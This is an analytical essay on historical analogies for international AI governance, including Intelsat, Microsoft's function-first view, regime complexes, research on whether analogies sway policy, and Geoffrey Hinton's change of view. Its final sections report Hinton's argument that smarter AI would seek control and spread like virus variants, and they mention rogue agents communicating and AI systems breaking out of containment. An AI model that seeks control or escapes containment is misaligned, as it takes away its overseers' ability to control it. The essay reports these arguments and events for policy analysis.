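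Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system, which gave the United States about 60 per cent. New members could reduce its share, but never below 50.5 per cent. For important decisions, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. If the members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, the required support fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore only delay such a decision. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

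Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. By then its members were renegotiating the terms, as the interim agreement had provided for. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent, began transferring management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and opened membership to any country in the UN's telecommunications union. Many developing countries joined. The United States had agreed to less influence later in exchange for speed and control at the start, when the most important technical choices had to be made.

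MacAskill and Hadshar think a similar bargain could work for AGI. A small group of allies would begin under a temporary agreement. Votes would be weighted, and the most important decisions would need larger majorities. Other countries could join later with more limited access to the technology. Allies would get a share of the benefits and some say in the project's development. The United States would gain talent, legitimacy and more secure access to suppliers such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML.

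Forethought also describes weaknesses in the comparison with Intelsat. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets, yet American export rules still made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain some technical information. Sharing an AGI system would be much harder, because the same system could do both commercial and military work. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project limited to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would have less trouble with trust. But this would leave out Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies are a main reason for the United States to want partners.

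Governments also controlled more of the satellite industry than they do of the AI industry. American government agencies had developed much of the early technology and had a monopoly on the rockets that could launch a satellite. Congress could stop AT&T from building its own satellite network, whereas a government today would have to bring in companies that already build frontier AI.

Satellite communications, unlike AI, also required something very close to a landing right. Signals from space were useless without ground stations, which other countries had to build or allow on their soil, and an international conference allocated the radio frequencies. The United States therefore needed foreign consent even though it did not need foreign technology. An American company can sell an AI service abroad over existing networks, so allies' bargaining power depends mainly on chips and researchers.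 That power could shrink if the United States built enough chip factories at home.

Intelsat also worked without the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States. The United States kept the early negotiations out of the UN, partly because it feared Soviet delays, and the Soviet Union's competing system, which began in 1971, stayed small. China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but they expect a small group of allies to be more feasible. A project limited to allies would settle relations among them but might intensify the race with China.

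The two do not claim that an international AGI project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is clearly better than the other models. MacAskill (2026) has since sketched a version he likes in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, which also appeared as Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A few democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and frontier training elsewhere would be banned. He describes the sketch as closer to work in progress, and says most of the gains would come from giving the project a monopoly and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

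Intelsat provides little evidence about that second aim. Its voting rules gave allies influence over budgets and launches, but they were never tested against an American government that wanted to take the satellites for itself. If the computers were mostly in the United States, a president could ignore the other members' 48 per cent of the votes. Spreading the computers and control of the models across several countries, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan intended for atomic plants, would protect the other members better than votes would.

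Intelsat's history also suggests that such a body may not last. From the 1970s it faced competition from national and regional satellites, and later from fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Microsoft's conclusion: choose the function first

Microsoft's collection grew out of a workshop it held in October 2023. Brad Smith, its president, and Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI, concluded that the question "should be less about which institutional analogy is most apt" than about the functions AI needs. Ho and colleagues had reached much the same view a few months earlier. Smith and Crampton want international work on AI to control global risks, make national rules compatible, and provide wide access to the technology. They think several bodies could contribute to each goal.

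Morse's chapter offers a more practical way to choose. She asks governments to settle first which problem of cooperation is the most urgent:

- If they disagree about whether AI is dangerous, a scientific panel like the IPCC may help most.
- If they agree on the danger and good practice would be enough to contain it, they could write shared standards, as the Basel Committee does for banks.
- If they expect some countries to ignore the standards, they need outside pressure of the kind that ICAO and the FATF rely on.

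Morse's advice fits AI fairly well for single risks, though governments agree more about some risks than others. They largely agree that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons, but they still argue about whether companies could lose control of advanced systems. Morse suggests starting with subjects with broad agreement and leaving the most contested, such as military AI, until later. Governments also don't need to agree on definitions first. They have negotiated 13 agreements against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is.

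She also warns against judging a body by its legal powers. The UN Security Council can authorise war but seldom does, while the FATF has changed banking around the world without a treaty. The FATF's example should encourage people who doubt that the great powers will ratify an AI treaty. Less encouragingly, she links the success of ICAO, the IAEA and the FATF directly to support from powerful countries, above all the United States.

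Microsoft's plan would have national AI safety institutes develop common standards while each government supervised the companies based in its territory. The company has an interest in dealing with its home government instead of an international inspector. But Trager's group, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, also prefers national regulators, because any inspector who sees how a frontier model works could leak it.

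### A regime complex and its costs

If different functions suit different bodies, governments may never create a single organisation for AI. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick (2024) instead predict a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions. They thought the search for one institution had already faded less than a year after OpenAI's leaders called for an IAEA for AI.

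Climate policy is handled by a complex of institutions, none of which has authority over the rest. Countries negotiate under a UN treaty, the IPCC assesses the science, separate funds and development banks provide money, the G20 discusses policy, and large cities have formed their own coalition.

Klein and Patrick give three reasons why AI will probably follow this pattern. Governments have to make progress on several issues at once, including science, access and military use. They also need different participants for different tasks, since a UN body can include everyone while a few allies with advanced AI can move faster. And a loose set of bodies can begin with voluntary principles, without waiting years for a treaty. A small group's voluntary rules can later gain more legal force. Morse notes that the UN Security Council wrote some of the FATF's recommendations on terrorist financing into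 its own resolutions.

Much of the prediction has come true. AI now has a UN scientific panel, a separate International AI Safety Report, a UN dialogue, a network of national safety institutes and, since September 2026, a US-China agreement to hold talks. Governments set these up at different times and for different reasons, and no organisation coordinates them.

Some of the costs that Klein and Patrick expected have also appeared. They warned of duplication, and the two scientific assessments partly overlap. They warned of gaps, and the UN panel's mandate excludes military AI. They also warned of incoherence. The EU treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, while California's frontier law starts at 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations meets only the EU threshold. With responsibility spread over so many bodies, voters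 and other governments may struggle to establish who should have acted when something goes wrong.

Governments can also choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements, which political scientists call forum shopping. A country that dislikes a strict standard in one organisation can support a weaker one elsewhere and claim to be cooperating, or it can found a rival body. Klein and Patrick think this is especially likely between adversaries such as the United States and China. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and the G7, which does not include China, published its own code of conduct for AI developers soon afterwards. Washington's preference in 2026 for direct talks with Beijing rather than a UN regulator may be another example, although such talks could also settle matters that would take years to negotiate among 193 countries.

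Companies can do the same on a smaller scale. A developer could train its models where the rules are lightest and then cite a voluntary international code as proof of good conduct. ICAO has avoided much of this because a weak aviation authority cannot escape ICAO audits by joining another organisation, and because the countries that airlines most want to reach use ICAO standards. By contrast, Klein and Patrick describe how discord among the major powers produced extreme fragmentation in cyberspace.

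They recommend that governments agree on common principles early and include rivals where they can, as Britain did when it invited China to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. That could reduce contradictions between the bodies. It would do less about lenient forums, because two organisations can endorse the same principle but disagree on what counts as meeting it.

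## Do analogies change what policymakers choose?

People who call for a CERN, an IPCC or an IAEA for AI presumably hope that the name will persuade governments. Maas goes further and argues that the analogy in such a name shapes what people think AI is. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether leaders reason from comparisons or pick them afterwards to defend a choice, and the best-known study of this question is about a war.

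### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

By early 1965 the government of South Vietnam was losing to communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. President Johnson began sustained bombing of the North in March. In July he announced he would raise the number of American troops in the South from 75,000 to 125,000.

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) draws on interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents, and concludes that three analogies the officials had in mind partly explain these decisions. In Korea, the United States had stopped a communist invasion of the South in 1950, but China joined the war when American forces came near its border. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia to avoid a war, and had to fight him a year later. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists surrounded a remote French base and forced it to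 surrender, which ended French rule in the region.

Khong argues that an analogy helps a leader with six tasks. Korea, the most influential of the three, shows how they work:

1. Defining the situation. North Vietnam was attacking a neighbour, as North Korea had.
2. Judging the stakes. If the United States did nothing, communist governments would attack elsewhere.
3. Finding a response. The United States could send troops.
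4. Predicting success. American troops had kept South Korea out of communist hands.
5. Judging whether the response was right. Defending the victim of an invasion had been just.
6. Warning of dangers. Too strong an attack on the North could bring China in again.

The comparison was weakest on the first task. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) describes the Korean War as directed by the major communist powers and the war in Vietnam as having local roots. George Ball, the under-secretary of state and the main opponent of escalation, had made a similar case inside the government in October 1964. He pointed out that the United States had a UN mandate in Korea and none in Vietnam, that South Korea had a stable government, and that the Korean War began with an open invasion instead of slow infiltration.

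### Did the analogy come first?

The usual objection is that Johnson's officials had already decided to fight in Vietnam, because they wanted to contain communism and Johnson feared that losing a country to it would hurt him politically. On this view, they then cited Korea and Munich to make the decision look respectable.

Khong replies that officials also used the analogies in private, where they had no public audience to persuade. At a White House meeting in July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked his colleagues whether they could not see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich".

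He also looks at which option the government chose. Containment was a reason to fight, but it did not determine how to fight. Officials could have bombed the North heavily at once, as some military leaders wanted, or increased the pressure slowly. The memory of China's entry into the Korean War favoured increasing it slowly, and Johnson did so. If the analogy had been only rhetoric, it would not predict the details of the policy.

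This is a better answer than the evidence from private meetings, because officials also have to persuade one another in private. Even so, Johnson could have feared China without thinking of Korea, since China had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes the same debate differently, as a choice between Munich, which called for escalation, and Korea, which stood for a "quagmire to be avoided". Both readings of Korea were possible because the war had ended in a costly stalemate, so something other than the war itself has to explain why a leader chose one of them.

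The Dien Bien Phu analogy also supports both sides. Ball used the French defeat as a warning. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote Johnson a memo on whether the comparison was useful, and concluded that the United States was not in France's position. Officials evidently thought an analogy could influence the president, since Bundy took the trouble to rebut one. But they examined the unwelcome comparison more strictly than the welcome one, as people do when they already lean towards an answer.

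Khong's case is therefore good but not conclusive. The analogies probably had more effect on how the United States fought than on whether it fought. Even this conclusion required declassified papers and interviews, and the papers became available years after the decisions.

### Why some comparisons come to mind

Khong draws on psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies poorly. Two heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 are especially relevant.

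People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Johnson's officials remembered Korea easily because several had served in government during the Korean War. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been responsible for East Asia at the State Department when the war began. Dien Bien Phu was a French experience, and Ball, who took it most seriously, had worked as a lawyer for French clients.

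The representativeness heuristic leads people to judge what kind of thing they face by how closely it resembles a typical example. Vietnam, like Korea, was divided into a communist north and a south allied with the United States. People who judge by resemblance tend to neglect base rates, meaning how often something happens in general. An official reasoning this way would compare Vietnam with Korea and not ask how often foreign armies had defeated guerrillas.

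Both heuristics probably affect the choice of model bodies for AI. The IAEA appears in the news during nuclear crises, and many educated people can name CERN. Few have heard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission or the UN committee on atomic radiation, though either could be as instructive. Advocates also tend to start from one successful organisation. The base rate is less encouraging, since most of the treaties in Hoffman's 2022 study had failed to produce their intended effects.

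*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) recounts the historian Ernest May's 1973 finding that policymakers often take the first comparison that occurs to them without testing whether it fits. Lawyers have similar habits. In his review of AI analogies for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas quotes the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who thinks that heuristics lead people to see a new technology "through existing frames", and that a preference for the status quo then makes them comfortable with existing law.

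A heuristic can still give the right answer. Officials rarely have time to study every possible precedent, and a familiar one is at least easier to check. The heuristics explain how a poor comparison can enter a discussion, but they are not evidence that it determined the decision.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can separate the effect of a comparison from the reasons for choosing it, because researchers randomly assign who reads it. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran five experiments with nearly 1,500 people. In one, participants read a short report on rising crime in an invented city and suggested how to respond. Everyone saw the same crime figures, but half the participants read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city.

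About 75 per cent of people who read a text calling crime a beast wanted more policing and punishment, compared with about 56 per cent of those whose text called it a virus. The rest preferred social reforms such as better schools. The gap was larger than the usual difference between Democrats and Republicans on the question. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime figures instead. Maas cites the result but cautions that most people who read the virus version still chose policing and punishment.

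Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014. Unlike the original study, theirs included a version without either metaphor and measured some participants' views before they read anything. Reading any version made people favour enforcement more, and the metaphor had no detectable effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that American opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and reported new experiments in which the metaphor still had an effect.

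Analogies probably have a small effect that depends on the wording and the state of opinion. Governments discussing AI have interests at stake and opponents who argue the other side, unlike participants in the crime experiments, who were given a problem in a city they had never heard of and faced no opposing arguments.

### Reminders of nuclear accidents

The Marist Poll tested comparisons on a real and familiar issue, nuclear energy, in a split-sample survey of 2,544 US adults. Some people heard a passage about nuclear power in general, while others heard one that mentioned the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. Everyone then gave their views on nuclear energy.

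The people who heard about accidents were not significantly more hostile to nuclear power, but the effect differed between supporters of different parties. This suggests that the reminders mostly hardened existing views. Even a real accident may not change opinion for long. American support for nuclear power fell after Three Mile Island in March 1979 but recovered by that summer, and lasting opposition grew only in the early 1980s.

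Most respondents had probably heard of at least one of these accidents, so they learned little from the passage. A comparison can influence people more when the subject is unfamiliar. Most voters are unfamiliar with international control of AI, but the officials who negotiate it are not.

### Presidents who cite history

Blair and colleagues tested analogies in a way closer to how political leaders use them. In three survey experiments in 2023 and 2024, 4,444 Americans read about a fictional crisis set in 2030 and a president's response to it. In the main comparison, everyone read about the same response, but only some saw the president justify it with a historical event.

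| Experiment | People | Crisis | President's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,166 | China invades Taiwan, or builds a military base in Panama | Munich, or the Cuban missile crisis |
| 2 | 1,809 | Mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, or a nuclear crisis with Iran | The Bosnian War, or the wars in Vietnam or the Philippines |
| 3 | 1,469 | China invades Taiwan | Munich, tested against a "gut" feeling and expert advice |

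On average, the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when he cited history than when he gave no reason. The effect was broadly similar among Democrats and Republicans. Comparisons that argued against an alternative worked less well than those that supported the president's own plan. For example, when he cited Vietnam or the Philippines to explain why he would not overthrow Iran's government, the effect on support for his limited air strike was not statistically significant.

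In the third experiment, a president who cited Munich did better than one who cited his gut feeling, but no better than one who cited experts from the Defense and State Departments. Much of the 7.4-point benefit may therefore come from offering any serious reason.

The researchers also measured how people's views of the policy and the president changed. The share who thought the policy would succeed rose by 7.8 points, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its costs rose by 5.8. The largest change, 14.2 points, was in how favourably people saw the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history. If this carries over to AI, a politician who calls for an IAEA for AI may improve their own reputation more than they increase support for inspections.

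Blair and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research mostly found weak effects or none from analogies. In Chile, comparing police brutality with the Pinochet dictatorship raised support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it. Blair and colleagues' own working paper covers foreign policy crises, in which the public knows little at first and relies on what leaders say.

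None of these experiments tested officials. Blair and colleagues expect officials to respond much as the public does, because the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that experimental results from the public tend to hold for elites. That is a reasonable guess for an official who reads one paragraph and answers one question, but an official who negotiates for months has advisers, instructions from a minister, and colleagues like Ball who point out where the comparison fails. Officials may still care about these results because a popular comparison makes a policy easier to defend at home.

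### Five stages at which metaphors could act

Maas looks beyond single decisions. He thinks a metaphor can influence policy on a technology at five stages, often long before any government votes:

1. Invention. Engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped to keep the idea alive after General Motors cancelled its early model. In the Soviet Union, ideological attacks on the comparison between people and machines turned researchers away from trying to build thinking machines.
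2. Research on effects. The comparison of software with legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study what software does to society.
3. The political agenda. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and landmines by stressing the horrible injuries they cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
4. Policymaking. Early debates about nanotechnology drew on asbestos and genetically modified crops, which directed attention towards particular dangers.
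5. Legislation and court cases. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools that store copies of their work. Defenders compare them with an inspector who takes measurements of every picture and keeps none of them.

The clearest example of the fifth stage comes from internet law. In the mid-2000s, people sued search engines in American courts, accusing them of censorship, and the courts tended to compare a search engine to a newspaper editor. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1974 that a state could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply. By that analogy, a court could not order a search company to include a page in its results. If the judges had instead compared the search engine to a telephone company, which has to carry everyone's calls, they might have reached the opposite result.

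Judges give written reasons, so the comparison is visibly part of the decision. But the objection to Khong applies here too, because a judge who wanted the company to win could have chosen the newspaper comparison to justify that ruling.

For more than a decade, the American military also described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this supported the creation of US Cyber Command and expanded the armed forces' role in computer security. Each of the older domains already had forces responsible for it, so calling the internet a domain made a new command look like the natural next step. But the United States also faced growing attacks on its computers, and would probably have made someone responsible for computer security whatever it called the internet.

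Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, which gives an idea of how many compete at each stage. He groups them by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what unintended effects it has. Some draw attention to the same concerns as an international body proposed as a model. The bodies in the last column are suggestions and do not come from Maas.

| Comparison for AI | What it emphasises to policymakers | Body that deals with similar concerns |
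|---|---|---|
| A field of science | Openness, scientific freedom and sound methods | CERN |
| A strategic asset like nuclear weapons | Races between states and the spread of the technology | IAEA |
| A product | Safety rules and purchasing | Codex Alimentarius Commission |
| A global priority for the shared good | Sharing benefits and access | Gavi |

None of the 55 compares AI with the climate, so people who call for an IPCC for AI may be borrowing the panel's way of working without thinking of AI as like global warming. A reflected analogy seems less likely to have had much influence for the IPCC than for the IAEA.

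Maas's five stages show where analogies can influence policy, with examples from different technologies, but he does not measure how strong the influence is at any stage. He also stresses that policymakers cannot avoid comparisons, and that the danger is adopting one without noticing the alternatives.

### Sputnik and the race with China

The best-documented claim that an analogy changed AI policy concerns the Cold War rather than an international body. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) starts with AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space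 race.

In 2018, *Wired* magazine warned of an "AI Cold War" between the United States and China. A commission set up by Congress reported in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for the AI era, and recommended large public investment in chip factories. The next year, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. Boine argues that the Cold War comparison made export controls and the separation of the American and Chinese technology industries seem natural, and cooperation on safety seem naive.

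She notes that China's plan did not mention the United States or the Cold War, and that Canada had published its own AI strategy a few months earlier. American officials nevertheless read the Chinese plan as a challenge from a rival superpower. Their response gave China a reason to become independent of American technology, so the comparison helped bring about the rivalry it described.

This is plausible, but the order of events cannot show how much the comparison contributed. The commission wrote that the United States and China were not running in parallel lanes as the superpowers had in the space race. It also had a concrete reason to worry about chips, because most advanced ones came from a single company in Taiwan, about 110 miles from the Chinese mainland. That would have alarmed American officials even if nobody had mentioned Sputnik. A test like Khong's would check whether the Cold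 War comparison predicts a policy choice that the dependence on Taiwan does not. Export controls on chips are a better candidate for such a choice than the factories, because they resemble the restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc and do little to reduce American dependence.

Jeffrey Record, who studied the Munich and Vietnam analogies for the US Air Force, worried that future leaders would make decisions by analogy with a Cold War they knew little about. The Cold War also included arms control treaties and a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and writers who call AI a new Cold War could draw on those as easily as on the space race.

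### What officials in North Carolina said

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state government. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Five took place before the council released its AI roadmap in July 2026, and four took place afterwards.

The researchers sorted what the members said into 13 recurring themes. One was reasoning by analogy, which they defined as thinking about AI governance through "other technologies, institutions, or policy domains". For example, one member said AI reminded them of the debate about broadband ten years earlier, and described the large computing centres that AI needs as a matter of energy and land use.

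The interviews also led the researchers to add bounded rationality to their framework. This is the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited time, knowledge and attention, so they settle for an option that is good enough. Members said that some commitments moved only as fast as the state's staff could manage. They also looked for examples nearby, and one asked, "Who else has done this?" Staff studied other states' work, and the council's four subcommittees partly reflected what they found.

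Gaikwad and colleagues list reasoning by analogy separately from the signs of bounded rationality, such as searching for solutions nearby and reusing routines, and do not count how often members used it. The psychology of heuristics makes it plausible that analogies are another way of coping with limited time and knowledge, but Gaikwad and colleagues do not make that connection.

Searching nearby also differs from reasoning by analogy. An official who copies another state's inventory of AI systems borrows a rule that someone already applies to AI, while one who treats AI like broadband has to assume that the two are similar enough for the same policy to work. Copying is safer, but it is possible only after someone else has acted, and no international inspectorate for AI exists to copy.

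The broadband comparison may have influenced the roadmap, which recommends training in AI skills and public access to computing power. These are roughly what a state would do if it saw AI as a service that rural and poor households might miss out on. But council members were already worried about unequal access, so the comparison may have only expressed that concern. Nine interviews, with no record of the options the council rejected, are not enough to tell whether the comparison affected its recommendations.

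### Did CERN, the IPCC or the IAEA change a decision on AI?

To apply Khong's test to the existing international bodies used as models for AI governance, a researcher would find a government decision on AI and ask whether the comparison explains details of the decision that other motives don't.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the most obvious case in which an analogy might have shaped policy, because supporters and critics both called it an IPCC for AI. But governments left out the IPCC's line-by-line approval and its panel of member states. If negotiators had used the IPCC as a model, the two bodies should be more alike. They may instead have learned from the IPCC what to avoid, as Johnson's officials learned from the Korean War to fear Chinese intervention in Vietnam. Even then, the UN already knew how to set up expert committees and would not have needed the comparison to create one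 on AI.

Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the panel, and richer countries wanted them to have less. Each side's position followed from what it stood to gain or lose, not from whether AI resembles the climate.

There is clearer evidence that policymakers used the comparison with CERN, since the Commission's RAISE pilot carries the label "CERN for AI". The phrase may have helped the project get onto the agenda and win support, which would be influence at Maas's third stage. But RAISE copies little of CERN's structure, so the comparison did not determine its design. The EU was also under pressure to catch up with the United States and China, and would probably have funded AI research without the comparison.

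No government has created an IAEA for AI, so the only decisions to explain are refusals. Trump objected to global control as such, and China could be reluctant to open its data centres whatever it thinks of the comparison with nuclear material. The best evidence that naming a model body matters is that Stubb avoids insisting on an IAEA-like agency within the UN, in case it puts off governments hostile to the UN. He seems to think that naming a model can lose support as well as gain it.

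The evidence so far is consistent with analogies to existing bodies affecting how politicians present AI projects, and perhaps which ideas reach them, but it does not show that these analogies changed what any government agreed to do. Researchers could test for such an effect more directly by showing officials the same proposal with and without the name of the IAEA. They could also ask the people who negotiated the UN panel which options they considered. The diplomats' drafts and memos would be better evidence, but Khong wrote 27 years after the decisions he studied, and historians may have to wait as long for the papers on AI.

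## Have experts changed their views of AI when their analogy changed?

Some experts have publicly explained why they changed their minds about AI. In June 2024 Kevin Kohler wrote in *Analysis of key AI analogies* that "changes in AI analogies can lead to worldview shifts". His only example was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and he did not explain how Hinton's shift happened. He also had the impression, from working with many kinds of experts, that they anchor their thinking in very different analogies.

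Hinton is a good test case because he has described his change of mind many times. If Kohler is right, the new comparison either came before Hinton's new view or led him to a conclusion he would not have reached from his other evidence.

### From poor copies of the brain to something better

Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, has worked for about 50 years on neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. He saw the film *The Terminator* in the 1980s, when his networks could do nothing better than a child could. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he was pleased that the world-destroying machine was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising.

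Hinton already worried about how people might use AI, including for autonomous weapons and fake news. But he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored" the danger that AI itself might wipe out humanity. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better and that his programs were "wimpy attempts" to mimic them.

Two things had changed Hinton's mind by early 2023. One was PaLM, a Google language model that shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. The other was his own research at Google on running language models with much less power. Digital computers use a lot of energy so that any machine can run a program in exactly the same way. Hinton was interested in cheaper analog hardware that would learn to use its own physical quirks, as he explained in the blurb for CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Knowledge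 learned that way would be tied to one piece of hardware. In an interview quoted in the online notes *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says this work made him "fully realize the advantage of being digital".

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, summarised that advantage. Thousands of identical copies of a model can learn together as follows:

1. Each copy studies different data.
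2. Each works out how its connections should change.
3. The copies average their changes, and every copy applies the average.
4. Every copy has now learned from data that only one of them saw.

If one copy of a model calculates that a connection's strength should rise by 0.04 and another calculates that it should fall by 0.01, both raise it by the average, 0.015. Copies of a large model do this for up to a trillion connections at once. Reading out a trillion numbers at one per second would take a person more than 31,000 years, and the numbers would be useless to a listener, whose brain has different connections. People have to teach each other in words, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

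The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which Hinton thought was at least a hundred times as many as the models behind ChatGPT had. Yet according to *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), he estimated that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person and suggested that it might have a better way of learning. He said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

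He then offered Lazarus a new comparison, saying it was as if aliens had landed and people had not noticed because the aliens spoke very good English.

### Did the aliens come first?

Hinton seems to have used the alien comparison to express a conclusion he had already reached. He reached it by comparing neural networks with brains, as he had for decades, but now the networks seemed to have the advantage. When he explained his alarm at the University of Toronto later in 2023, he again cited the rapid progress of language models and the ability of digital copies to share what they learn. The commentator Alberto Romero also thinks Hinton gave up a 50-year belief because of what systems like GPT-4 could do.

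We cannot tell from Hinton's own account whether the alien analogy changed his views, because he could be unaware of its influence. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's experiments on crime, hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. Imagining an alien mind may have helped Hinton stop treating the brain as the standard, but he names particular findings that would be reasons to change his mind even without the analogy.

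Other experts had much the same evidence and did not change their minds. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. According to Channel NewsAsia, LeCun argues that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to humanity's existence. The evidence alone therefore does not explain why he and Hinton disagree. They may be using different analogies, or they may have a technical disagreement about what language models can become.

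Analogies mattered more in the second half of Hinton's argument, where he went from "smarter than us" to "dangerous to us". In 2023 no AI system had tried to take control of anything important, so he argued from living things. He asked Lazarus to think of cases where a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. To show why anyone with goals tries to gain control, he described a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. He also compared AI systems that copy themselves to competing variants of a virus, where the fastest-spreading variant wins.

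These comparisons are disputable. Animals compete for control because they are descended from animals that did, and AI systems have no such ancestors. Hinton himself wrote in his 2023 summary that digital minds "did not evolve" and should therefore be less prone to religion and wars. He can answer that evolution might begin once AI systems copy themselves, and that control is useful for almost any goal. But critics should still challenge the comparisons, because his view of the danger depends on them much more than his view of the models' abilities does.

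### What Hinton has asked of governments

The record from 2023 to 2026 shows little connection between Hinton's new analogy and his advice to governments, which suggests that the analogy did not change his whole view of AI.

| When | Comparisons he was using | What he asked for or supported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Aliens who speak good English | Perhaps a treaty on weaponised AI like the Chemical Weapons Convention; he saw no chance of a pause |
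| September 2024 | Aliens, among others | National AI authorities and, in the long term, an international body |
| August 2025 | A mother and her baby | AI that cares about people |
| October 2025 | The same | A ban on developing superintelligence |
| October 2026 | Alien beings; oil, asbestos and tobacco companies | An international body for containment standards; no self-regulation by industry |
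| November 2026 | Alien beings | A slowdown, and more research on living with superintelligent AI |

When Hinton first compared AI to aliens, he had almost nothing to recommend. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he told a conference in May 2023 he had no simple answer. He thought stopping AI development might be rational but was too unlikely to hope for. His one reason for optimism was that every country faced the same threat and so had a reason to cooperate. He mentioned a treaty, but for a different problem, the use of AI by governments such as Russia's to make weapons. Later that month he signed a Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

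By 2024 Hinton wanted institutions to govern AI. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the page of a group of Western and Chinese scientists, lists him as a signatory of its Venice statement. Fortune (2024) reports that the signatories wanted countries to create authorities that could respond to AI incidents, cooperate with each other and eventually set up an international body. In October 2025 Hinton went further and joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (BetaKit, *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*). A year later he told The Times that people would be "fools" to develop it without scientific agreement that it could be done safely, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

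His image of AI as alien hardly changed over this period. In October 2026 he was still saying "we're creating alien beings", and he thought people had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). His view of how bad things could get had not changed either. But in 2023 he had dismissed a pause partly because China would not join one, and in November 2026 he doubted Anthropic's argument that it should press on in case China got there first. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) places him firmly among those who want to slow everything down.

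Events explain the change better than the analogy does. According to Constantin, Hinton told the Guardian after the attack on Hugging Face that rogue agents that could communicate with each other had seemed like science fiction a few years earlier and were now real. Other scientists and politicians had also begun to call for limits, so asking for them no longer seemed naive.

One of Hinton's 2026 demands fits the alien comparison closely. Kohler suggests that a first meeting with aliens would probably involve a few official representatives and strict containment, whereas AI already talks to people through millions of devices. In October 2026 Hinton signed a letter calling on developers to keep AI systems capable of cyberattacks off outside networks at first, which is roughly how a cautious government might treat an alien. But the demand need not come from the alien comparison. Some 400 scientists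 signed the letter, and an engineer who had never thought about aliens would also isolate a system after similar ones had broken out.

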